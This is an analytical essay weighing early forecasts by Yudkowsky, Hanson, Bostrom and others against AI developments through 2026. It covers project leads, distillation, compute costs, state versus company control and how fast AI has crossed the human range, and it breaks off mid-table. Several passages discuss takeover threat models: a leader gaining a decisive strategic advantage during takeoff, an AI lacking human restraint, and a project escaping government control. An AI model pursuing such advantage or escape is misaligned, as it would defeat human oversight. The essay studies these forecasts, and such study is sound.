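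AI can also replace teammates. In 2025 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues reported an experiment in which 776 Procter & Gamble employees developed ideas for new products. One person with AI produced work about as good as two people without it. Vinge had hoped that software would make groups more than the sum of their members, but in this experiment AI mostly substituted for the second member.

Vinge was right that amplification would spread through ordinary products, often without anyone calling it that. Hundreds of millions of people now use AI to write, program and look things up. But amplification did not prove easier than building AI, as he had expected, because the tools that amplify people most are language models, and engineers had to build capable AI first. Today's users are also hard to count as superhuman by his own standard, since he thought a person with a 1993 workstation could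 already ace any intelligence test and did not consider that superhuman.

A person and an AI working together can stay ahead of the AI alone if the person supplies facts it lacks or decides what is worth doing, however good its answers become. But someone who mainly checks those answers will eventually make them worse, as happened in chess.

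## Did one project pull far ahead of the rest?

Early writers disagreed about whether one AI project would pull far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky expected this to happen, in a scenario that became known as a "brain in a box in a basement", where a single system starts with few resources and soon becomes more capable than everyone else combined. Hanson expected growth to spread through the whole economy as many AI systems and their owners traded and copied improvements. Bostrom thought one project's chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage depended largely on how long takeoff lasted compared with the lag between the leader and its nearest rival.

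Hanson and Yudkowsky began their 2008 exchange with an imaginary company that Hanson called UberTool. It makes tools that help improve one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and waits until it can enter and dominate most industries. The closest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better tools for building tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But these inventions did not make the team radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson asked why a small AI project should do better.

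Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far ahead the winner of a technological race will finish. Leads grow when competitors have unequal resources and when each win makes the next one easier. They shrink when information leaks, when competitors use similar designs, and when they depend on one another for parts. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list but added how quickly a competitor's output improves the competitor itself. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not.

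### Can AI systems share what they learn?

Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay with whoever made them because AI projects in 2008 used very different designs, and nobody could buy ready-made knowledge and plug it into a new program. He argued that even two copies of the same program would form separate concepts if each saw an apple for the first time, so their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language".

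He was right about the raw contents of neural networks. Suppose two networks each have one unit that detects edges and one that detects colour, but in opposite orders. Averaging their weights position by position gives two units that each detect a mix of both. A layer's n units can be arranged in n! orders without changing what the network computes, and each feed-forward step in GPT-3 has 49,152 units. Two networks that start from different random weights will almost never end up with their units in the same order.

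Sharing is much easier when the networks have a common starting point. In 2022 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues further trained copies of one pretrained image network with different settings. Averaging the copies' weights often produced a network more accurate than the best single copy. Engineers can also connect different kinds of networks. In 2023 Haotian Liu and colleagues connected an OpenAI network that interprets images to a language model descended from Meta's LLaMA. They first trained only a small layer, with about five million weights, to translate between the two, and left both networks unchanged. They then trained the language model further to answer questions about pictures.

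Developers more often use distillation, in which they train one model on another's written answers without using its internals. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by DeepSeek's R1. The resulting model solved 73% of the problems on a difficult American school mathematics exam, compared with 47% when DeepSeek instead trained the same Alibaba model by reinforcement learning.

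Distillation can also produce a superficial copy. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its confident style and impressed human raters, but improved little on tasks the examples did not cover. Companies still try to stop the practice. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

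The evidence favours Hanson. Competitors have obtained a good deal of one another's learning through published weights and distillation, whereas Yudkowsky argued that one project's gains would stay with that project. In Yudkowsky's defence, leading companies rarely buy learned content from one another and usually pretrain their major models from scratch. He had expected this, because cheap computing makes it easier to share data and repeat the learning.

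Yudkowsky did better at predicting what kind of systems would compete. He understood Hanson to expect many specialised AIs that matched human ability only as a group. Yudkowsky doubted that an AI could do biology research as people do without also being able to learn many other jobs, and compared such an AI to an economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs. Today's leading models are generalists, as he expected, but several companies have one.

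### Did designs converge, and did secrets keep?

Methods have spread even more easily than learned content. Hanson predicted that AI designs would converge, because most technologies, such as cars, start in many forms and settle on a few once people learn what works. The transformer is now the standard design, so an improvement that one company publishes often works in a competitor's models with little change. Yudkowsky had wrongly assumed that projects would keep incompatible designs.

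Companies have become more secretive since the transformer appeared. RedMonk (2026), a software industry analysis firm, observes that frontier models (the most capable of their time) started out open and became closed, whereas open software usually led in programming languages and web servers. OpenAI disclosed GPT-3's size and the sources of its training text in 2020, but withheld both for GPT-4 in 2023.

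Some valuable secrets have lasted only a few months. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model on 12 September 2024 but did not explain its training in detail. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek published a model of similar ability together with its training method. OpenAI had already helped its rivals by showing that the approach worked and that accuracy rose when the model reasoned for longer.

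People also carry knowledge between companies. All eight inventors of the transformer eventually left Google, and most of them started companies. Dario Amodei, who had helped lead the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI, started Anthropic in 2021 with other former OpenAI employees. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in California, where courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that prevent people from joining a competitor.

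### How far ahead were the leaders?

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models took the top position, and the median model held it for about seven weeks.

The lead sometimes passed between models from the same company, so it changed companies fewer than 17 times. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, then OpenAI's o1 led for another 98, so the company stayed ahead for 194 days. Globaia, a website that charts the same index by laboratory, counts 12 changes of leading laboratory since GPT-4. Epoch also treats any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error.

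By mid-2026 the lead was so small that the top model differed by index. In Epoch's June figures, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 points to 161.0, while Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first on its index. In July the top three models on that index came from three companies and were within three points of one another. Six companies had a model scoring above 50, up from two in early June.

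The lag between the most capable models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, shows how quickly new abilities become available to everyone. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025. Since January 2026, it has measured an average lag of four months. Other tests give longer lags. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, separates those with public questions from those with private ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and the British government's AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimate the lag on computer security tasks. Epoch AI has also compared Chinese models with American ones.

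| Comparison | Source | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, general index, 2025 | Epoch AI | 3 |
| Open-weight models, general index, since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 |
| Open-weight models, public tests | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 |
| Open-weight models, private tests | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 |
| Open-weight models, computer security, 2026 | AISI | 4–7 |
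| Open-weight models, computer security, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6–7 |
| Chinese models behind American ones, since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

Open-weight models lag further behind on private tests than on public ones, which suggests that the lower figures understate the lag. Developers can prepare a model for public tests, either deliberately or because the questions ended up in its training text. It is also unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch's general index shows it growing slightly, whereas AISI found that the lag in computer security, which was six to ten months for most of 2025, had since fallen.

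All these comparisons depend on when companies release their models. If the leader keeps a finished model to itself for longer than its rivals do, the real lag is larger:

real lag = measured lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. If the leader waits seven months after training to release a model and the follower waits one, a four-month gap between their releases means a ten-month gap between when they finished training. Outsiders seldom know these delays. But OpenAI and Google both reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with unreleased models, so the two companies were close internally at that time as well.

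### Could someone do it in a basement?

In 2012 the basement picture was nearly accurate. Alex Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two gaming graphics cards in his bedroom at his parents' house. Leading models soon became far too expensive for that. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, though it labels the figure speculative. A modern data-centre chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training, so a single chip would need

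(6.6 × 10²⁵) / (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.65 × 10¹¹ seconds

or about 5,200 years. A company that wanted to finish in 100 days would need roughly 19,000 chips. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $92 million, before salaries and failed experiments.

Buildings and power supplies add much more to the cost. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said an AI data centre drawing one gigawatt costs $50–60 billion. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), capital spending by the largest data-centre companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release.

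Spending the most has not guaranteed the lead. Epoch estimates, again speculatively, that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, more than seven times its estimate for GPT-5. Yet GPT-5 came out a month later and scored about three points higher. In April 2026 DeepSeek's V4-Pro nearly matched GPT-5's score with about a seventh of its compute, which would cost less than $14 million at the same rental price. A small but well-funded company could afford that. But V4-Pro arrived eight and a half months after GPT-5, and a follower saves money because others have already found which methods work.

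Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), still takes the basement scenario seriously because he expects a different kind of AI, one that learns more like the brain does, to overtake language models. If he is right, the cost of training today's models may be a poor guide to what that AI would cost to train. The basement scenario has failed as a forecast of who would build the most capable AI up to 2026, but nobody can yet rule it out for a method that does not exist.

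### Comparing the lag with the length of takeoff

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom judged from earlier technological races that the second project usually follows the first by a few months to a few years. The Soviet Union, for example, tested an atomic bomb 49 months after the United States. If the nearest rival is four months behind, a leader whose takeoff lasts four days will finish almost four months before the rival starts, but if takeoff lasts four years, the rival will be 44 months into its own when the leader finishes. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, whoever has the first AI to go through a fast takeoff controls what happens next, while a slow takeoff leaves the outcome mostly to ordinary economic and political competition.

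For a takeoff that lasts months, the result depends on how much progress the leader makes during the lag. If AI doubles the leader's pace of research, four months of lag come to equal eight months of progress at the old pace. More generally,

progress gap = lag × increase in the leader's pace

| Leader's pace | Gap, in progress at the old pace | A similar gap in the past |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 months | GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro |
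| 2 times faster | 8 months | GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro |
| 10 times faster | 40 months | GPT-4 and the best models of July 2026 |
| 100 times faster | 33 years | AI in 1993 and AI in 2026 |

The formula assumes that the leader has worked at the faster pace for at least four months and that the rival speeds up in the same way four months after the leader does. If the rival never speeds up, the gap keeps widening, and a leader that began four months ahead would be 16 months ahead after a year at double pace.

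Doubling the leader's pace would probably not be enough for it to dominate, though a hundredfold increase might well be. A company with GPT-5.5 Pro could not have dominated a world in which everyone else had GPT-5. Even a large lead is decisive only if the leader uses it. The United States, for example, was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and did not take over the world. Bostrom discussed this case and argued that an AI might not share the doubts and aversion to risk that restrain human governments.

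The best argument for Hanson's view is that a leader would struggle to speed up alone. The major AI companies depend on many of the same chip manufacturers, and most of them sell access to their models to help pay for their computers, which lets rivals study the results. If AI assistants make research faster, several companies will probably have similar assistants within months. Since 2012 the field has switched to transformers and then added reasoning models, and neither change gave its inventors a lasting lead.

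Yudkowsky and Bostrom's best reply is that all these leaks happen at human speed. Employees take months to change jobs, and DeepSeek needed 130 days to publish its answer to OpenAI's reasoning model. A two-week takeoff would be over before the leaks helped a rival, and the leader could stop selling its best model, as UberTool would have done. Hanson's expectation of many competitors fits the years before takeoff well. The claim that one project could gain a decisive lead during takeoff is untested, because it is also compatible with a close race beforehand.

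Yudkowsky thought people would be in danger even if he was wrong to expect a single winner. He argued that many AIs might share their improvements with one another, but none of those improvements would work in a human brain. He compared humanity in an economy of such AIs to a country that nobody can invest in and that cannot adopt any new technology.

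## Did governments or private companies lead?

Every AI model to lead the field since GPT-3 came from a company, and no government has published a comparable one. Most early writers did not firmly predict a secret state project like the one that produced the atomic bomb, though people sometimes remember them that way and count the companies' lead against them. These writers also considered three separate questions: who would build advanced AI, whether governments would notice in time, and who would take control near the end.

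### What the early writers expected

Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist working in China, made the clearest forecast of state projects. In *The Artilect War* (2008), he predicted rival national institutions for building artificial brains, equivalent to NASA and the European Space Agency. He thought neither the American nor the Chinese defence ministry could risk letting the other get ahead. But he also expected brain building to become the world's largest industry, so he was not predicting a state monopoly. His project at Xiamen University had a budget of 3 million yuan over four years, or a little over $400,000 at the time.

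Carl Shulman studied races between states. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) compared advanced AI with nuclear weapons because people who doubted that regulation could slow AI had cited failed efforts to stop the bomb's spread. Two years later, Shulman and Armstrong (2011) described an "AI Manhattan Project", in which a state would try to keep advanced AI to itself for months or years. Because faster research could turn a short lead into a huge one, governments would have strong reasons to control such systems themselves. They presented this as a possibility, and a reader asked in the comments whether a race between companies such as IBM also deserved attention.

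*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) does not specify whether the racers are states or companies. In its model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, when a team does not mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

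Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that gives up a small amount of safety, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to a rival. The cut also adds ε/n to its risk of causing a disaster. The two effects balance when

s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. With μ = 1, two completely hostile states would choose s = ½ and run a 50% risk of disaster. Six companies with a third of that enmity would run the same risk, because only the product of e and n matters. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a race between companies is not necessarily safer than one between states.

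In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom made no firm prediction about who would build the first superintelligence. He thought brain emulation would need a large, well-funded project, but that a small team or even a lone hacker might make the last breakthrough in AI. He also distinguished the people who build a technology from those who control it. The Manhattan Project's physicists, for example, answered to the army and the president. Bostrom expected that governments would probably try to nationalise any project on their territory that they thought was close to takeoff, which could happen even if a company did all the building.

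Other writers imagined private builders. Yudkowsky and two donors founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 as a small charity that intended to write a seed AI itself. Hanson wrote about an imaginary company called UberTool. Vinge argued in 1993 that laws against such machines would only ensure that somebody else got them first, because every advance in automation brought economic and military advantages.

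### Why a state project seemed natural

The essay *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* predicts that the American military would eventually confiscate a private project from "Google or Goldman Sachs", unless the military was already secretly ahead. Another version of the essay cites the Manhattan Project, the Space Race and ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, as evidence that the American government makes breakthroughs when it really tries. That version also quotes Sam Altman, who wrote before he co-founded OpenAI that governments would be "likely to out-resource any private company" once they were serious about superhuman AI.

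The history of AI also gave reason to expect governments to lead. In 1963 ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $2.2 million for a computing project that included its AI group. ARPA kept paying about $3 million a year into the 1970s, and AI laboratories at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon relied heavily on similar grants.

Japan's Fifth Generation project was the most famous civilian example. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry started it in 1982 as a ten-year effort to build computers that could converse, translate, interpret pictures and reason from stored knowledge. The engineers chose logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules much like Cyc's, and designed computers that could apply many rules at once. Other governments reacted quickly. DARPA, as ARPA was then called, spent about $1 billion over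 a decade on its own programme, and Britain started another. American companies formed a research consortium, where Lenat began Cyc.

The Japanese engineers built working parallel computers, but ordinary workstations improved so fast that few customers wanted specialised ones. By 1992, nobody had built the conversational computer, and the New York Times reported that the government had spent more than $400 million and was offering to give the software away.

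Japan's Fifth Generation project shows why the Manhattan Project was a poor guide to AI development. By the time the American government committed to the bomb, physicists had discovered fission and could calculate that a bomb was probably feasible. The Japanese planners had no comparable theory of intelligence. They committed to one method in 1982, but a different one eventually worked.

### How companies came to pay for it

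University researchers made the 2012 breakthrough, but companies soon hired many of them. Google bought the start-up founded by AlexNet's three creators in 2013 and DeepMind in 2014, and Facebook hired LeCun. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, then created a for-profit arm in 2019 because it expected to need billions of dollars. According to Stanford University's AI Index, companies produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024.

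After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. The older costs in this table are rough conversions to today's money.

| Spending | Who paid | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | US government | $35 billion | $9 billion |
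| Apollo programme, 1960–1973 | US government | $300 billion | $23 billion |
| Fifth Generation, 1982–1992 | Japanese government | $1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Civilian AI research, 2025 | US government | About $3 billion | About $3 billion |
| Capital spending planned for 2026 | Four US companies | $725 billion | $725 billion |

The comparison exaggerates the gap. The companies' total is for buildings and equipment, including warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, whereas the government's figure is for non-defence research. But even the $32 billion a year that a bipartisan group of senators proposed in 2024 for civilian AI research would be less than a twentieth of what the four companies planned to spend.

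Companies could spend so much because even a flawed language model is useful enough to sell, and the revenue helps pay for the next one, whereas an atomic bomb is worth nothing until it works and only a government would buy one. If a training run costs $1 billion, five million subscribers paying $20 a month bring in that much in ten months, before the cost of running the model. The largest companies could also use profits from advertising, software and cloud services. Some of the spending is a bet on future sales, so it could fall if those sales disappoint.

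The prediction that governments would build advanced AI has failed so far. De Garis correctly predicted a giant AI industry, but the national institutions he expected did not appear. The Singularity Institute never built a seed AI and later turned to theory and public warnings. Hanson did better by thinking about companies, and Vinge was right that competition would keep the work going.

Altman's remark is harder to judge because it applies only once governments are serious. The American defence budget, at roughly $1 trillion, is larger than the four companies' combined plans, but matching those plans would take most of it. Taking over a company that already has the chips and staff would be much cheaper, which is a reason to take Bostrom's forecast about control seriously even though governments did not do the building.

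### Did governments notice?

Bostrom wrote in 2014 that intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard for promising AI projects. He expected them to start once many prestigious scientists thought superintelligence might be near, but he could not rule out that the agencies would fail completely. Officials might avoid the subject if they associated it with hype, and companies might lobby against warnings. Bostrom noted that even the Manhattan Project had needed an "extraordinary" effort by a few physicists, who persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt.

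He also thought AI would be hard to monitor because the research required "only a personal computer". The leading models now require data centres that are visible from the air. Governments also noticed the technology fairly early. China published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. In October 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT appeared, the American government restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by making a version for China with slower connections, and officials tightened the rule a year later to cover it. They have since loosened the policy in places. In December 2025 President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 chip if the government received 25% of the revenue.

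The Mint opinion article *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* says Washington was "concerningly disengaged" from overseeing AI until very recently. This is a fair criticism of its regulation of American companies, but the chip controls show that officials recognised AI's strategic importance years earlier. Bostrom's fear that governments would overlook AI altogether has not come true.

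Noticing the start of an intelligence explosion would be much harder, because it could begin with a model that a company has not released. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article, reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think it is no longer safe to release their most powerful internal models. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, suggested that the law require outside evaluators inside AI companies and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. Those rules would give officials some warning, but without them a government depends heavily on what the companies tell it. Nobody yet knows whether a government in that position would notice an intelligence explosion in time.

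### Will the state take control?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, but Congress has not created one. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites the recommendation as part of growing demand for government involvement. It also claims that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. If so, the state would have a reason to take charge of security even if it left the research to the laboratories.

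Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to connect the computers and data of the national laboratories so that scientists can use AI in their research. His order compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but it is less of a state project than that suggests, partly because it relies on private companies for much of the technology.

In June 2026, Trump said the US government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public fund. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that people call for political control of every major new technology in the name of safety, jobs or sharing wealth. A minority shareholding would give the government a share of the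 profits, but not necessarily any say over what a company builds.

In September the administration accepted voluntary commitments from six companies, which signed an accord at the White House. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The signatories promised internal controls, teams to monitor their models, outside auditors and independent board committees. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) adds that the White House was considering making the commitments binding.

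In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). In November the Justice Department created its own task force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). Neither body runs an AI project. On 3 December officials met the companies to set deadlines for the accord. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). They therefore had three months from signing the accord to hire an auditor, whereas Yudkowsky expected a whole takeoff to last weeks at most.

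Some AI companies now want the government to have more power over AI than it has assumed so far. Amodei suggested letting the government block training runs and releases, and Altman called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, replied that only large companies, not start-ups, could afford such rules. By early December, Congress had passed no new law in response. Ackerman (2026) goes further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calling for public ownership because he considers AI a weapon of mass destruction.

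People who expect a government takeover think fear will eventually overcome this reluctance. In *IV. The Project*, from *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that frightening demonstrations, such as an AI hacking critical systems on its own, will convince officials that AI is a decisive military technology. A mild test of this prediction came on 30 November, when Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Experts said the attack needed impractical amounts of computing power, and the administration said recent discoveries of this kind posed no immediate and widespread threat. No takeover followed, but a practical attack might have produced a different response.

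*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* answers with the example of electricity. Every tank and missile factory depends on it, yet governments mostly buy it from private suppliers. The example is less persuasive if one AI project can gain a decisive lead, since no electricity company could have used its generators to overpower the state. The US government has taken over private industry before, running the railways from 1917 to 1920 under powers granted by Congress, but in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without such powers.

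*International cooperation vs. AI arms race* lists three ways a private project might escape government control: takeoff could come as a surprise, the developers could hide, or they could move to a country that would protect them. Hiding has become much harder now that leading projects need huge data centres, which also make moving slow and expensive. A surprise is still possible, especially if officials see only the models that companies release.

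The Chinese state already directs private companies more closely than the American government does. A hedge fund paid for DeepSeek, and Alibaba is an ordinary listed company, but the government finances chip manufacturing and requires companies to register public chatbots. In an opinion article, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that Beijing uses every tool of state power to give Chinese companies an advantage. The Chinese government would face fewer legal obstacles than the American government if it took over a leading developer. American officials would then have the motive that Shulman and Armstrong described in 2011, distrust of a rival state with sole control of an intelligence explosion.

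## Has progress towards human level been sudden or gradual?

Most early claims about speed concern what happens after machines reach human level. No machine has clearly reached that level in every field, so the record since 2012 is mainly evidence about progress towards it. Slow progress up to that point is compatible with a very fast takeoff afterwards.

### How fast is fast?

In 2008 Yudkowsky said that by "fast" he meant weeks or hours. But ten days later, in his published exchange with Hanson, he wrote that his argument would still hold if the intelligence explosion took two years. A processor running at two billion steps per second takes about 10¹⁵ steps in a week, 10¹⁷ in two years and 10¹⁹ in a century, a range he considered narrow. Hanson answered that if people noticed such an AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project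 secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they last, and thought a slow one less likely than a fast or moderate one. Hanson instead looked at the growth of the whole economy. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he estimated that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years as hunters and every 900 years as farmers, and that industry cut the doubling time of world output to about 15 years. Each era grew 60 to 250 times as fast as the one before. If machines brought a similar jump, he wrote, the economy would double every week to month. Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives a slower range, from about three weeks to three months.

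| Author | Speed | How long it takes | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Foom | Weeks or hours, possibly two years | When an AI can strongly improve itself |
| Bostrom | Fast | Minutes to days | Human level |
| Bostrom | Moderate | Months to years | Human level |
| Bostrom | Slow | Decades to centuries | Human level |
| Hanson | New era of growth | Economy doubles every few weeks or months | When growth clearly leaves its usual range |

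Much of the disagreement comes from the differences in the last column. GPT-4 already beat the average person on many exams in March 2023. If Bostrom's takeoff is counted from then, it has lasted more than three and a half years, which rules out his fast version. Yudkowsky counted from when an AI can keep improving itself, and he thought people might need some years to get an AI to that point. He also thought an AI would probably get there well before it could write its own textbooks on AI theory, so part of his foom could happen below human level.

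In the comments under his post *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky gave another reason to expect self-improvement either to stall or to explode, which was that people can follow only a small part of the range of possible speeds. A commenter named Phil replied that people would do all the work of improving an AI, possibly for many years, until it became very intelligent. The early stages would therefore be limited to human working speed, and even afterwards the AI would need people to build parts for it.

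### From a dull person to Einstein

Yudkowsky expected AI to pass through the human range quickly because he thought the range was narrow. *My Childhood Role Model* describes a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein all near the left end, the last two almost touching. Both people have the same brain structures with minor genetic differences, and he thought a chimpanzee could not tell them apart. When Yudkowsky showed this drawing at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said Einstein should be far off to the right. Bostrom later made a comparison like Yudkowsky's in his book.

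The drawing compares brain designs, but a forecast needs a length of time. Yudkowsky's best evidence for a quick crossing comes from evolution. Astral Codex Ten calculates that if brains have been evolving for 500 million years and people split from chimpanzees seven million years ago, the last stage took 1.4% of the time. AI research began in about 1955, so 1.4% of its history is roughly one year. The comparison is forced, as the blog says, but it shows how little warning Yudkowsky thought people might get.

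Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who took up much of Hanson's case for gradual change, replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could produce a huge gain in those abilities. The blog compares this to a company with excellent products but no sales department, whose sales soar when it opens one. AI companies are already trying to make their systems useful, so fewer such gains should remain. Yudkowsky accepted that this would change the shape of the curve, but he did not think it would make progress smooth.

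Chess doesn't fit well with the idea that the range of human ability is narrow. The first complete programs appeared in the late 1950s, and by 1967 the program Mac Hack played about as well as an ordinary club player. It took another 30 years for a computer to beat the world champion. Go programs could beat complete beginners by the late 1960s, casual club players by about 2000, and the best professionals in 2016, so progress from club player to top professional took about half as long as progress from beginner to club player.

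In Go, that climb ended abruptly. DeepMind rated AlphaGo at 3,144 when it beat the European champion in October 2015 and at 3,739 when it beat Lee Sedol five months later. Chess programs gained roughly 40 points a year between 1983 and 1997, a rate at which AlphaGo's 595-point gain would have taken about 15 years. Both Yudkowsky, who cites AlphaGo as a sudden jump, and Christiano, who cites chess programs as gradual progress, are right about their examples.

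Language models have crossed the human range much faster in some fields. In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published a test of school competition mathematics. A doctoral student who did not especially like mathematics scored about 40% on it, and a three-time Olympiad gold medallist scored 90%. A Google model reached 50% in 2022, and OpenAI's o1 reached about 95% in 2024. In programming contests, OpenAI placed GPT-4 in the bottom 5% of human entrants in March 2023 and o3 in the top 0.2% in December 2024.

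| Field | Lower point | Upper point | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Club player, 1967 | World champion, 1997 | 30 years |
| Go | Club player, about 2000 | Leading professional, 2016 | 16 years |
| School competition mathematics | Student who dislikes the subject, 2022 | Olympiad gold medallist, 2024 | 2 years |
| Programming contests | Bottom 5% of entrants, 2023 | Top 0.2%, 2024 | 21 months |

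The shorter times do not show that the human range is narrower in mathematics than in chess. Faster progress also shortens the crossing, and the compute behind language models grew about fivefold a year. A fairer test compares the time spent inside the human range with the time spent reaching it, but the result depends on when the approach began. The crossing in competition mathematics took two years out of 67 if the approach began with the Perceptron in 1957, or two out of four if it began with GPT-3 in 2020.

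Yudkowsky's line fits general ability even less well than it fits exam and contest results. This weakens another reply he could make, that he was describing general minds and those tests measure narrow skills. In late 2025 the best agents completed only 2.5% of real freelance projects acceptably, months after models had reached the gold-medal standard in mathematics. AI has been close to Einstein in one kind of work and below the village idiot in another, so no single point on the line describes it. By the scoring rule used for the other claims, the claim that the human range is narrow rates as mixed, because AI crossed that range quickly in work with checkable answers, crossed it slowly in chess, and has not finished crossing it in ordinary jobs.

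### Why steady gains can look sudden

Part of the dispute about jumps comes from the way tests convert ability into scores. A common assumption is the kind of S-shaped curve that Ho, Denain and colleagues used to compare models. In its usual form, the logistic function, a model of ability a succeeds at a task of difficulty d with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

To find the gap for a given score, one turns the formula round: a − d = ln(p / (1 − p)). That gives −2.94 for a score of 5% and +2.94 for 95%, so ability has to rise by 5.9 units to go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding. Suppose a model starts 5 units below the difficulty of a test and its makers improve it by 2 units every year:

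| Year | a − d | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0.7% |
| 1 | −3 | 5% |
| 2 | −1 | 27% |
| 3 | 1 | 73% |
| 4 | 3 | 95% |
| 5 | 5 | 99% |

In the first year people see almost no progress. Between years 2 and 3 the score jumps by 46 points, and by year 5 progress seems to have stopped, although the model has improved at the same pace throughout. On a test that mixes easy and hard questions, the score rises over a longer period.

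Chess ratings use the same curve. Going from an expected score of 5% to 95% is a rise of 5.9 units, or 1,023 rating points. Chess programs gained about 40 points a year, so that rise took them about 26 years, and nobody mistook their progress for a jump. Models now get through AI tests much faster. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, finds that leading tests often stop distinguishing between the best models within two years of release. A score that rises from 5% to 95% in two years gains about 3 units a year.

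ARC-AGI-3 is an even faster case. The ARC Prize Foundation released this set of small interactive games in March 2026. The games come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. The foundation reported the following best scores, using its standard software to connect each model to the games:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Rise per month |
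|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | −5.3 | |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | −0.8 | 1.1 |
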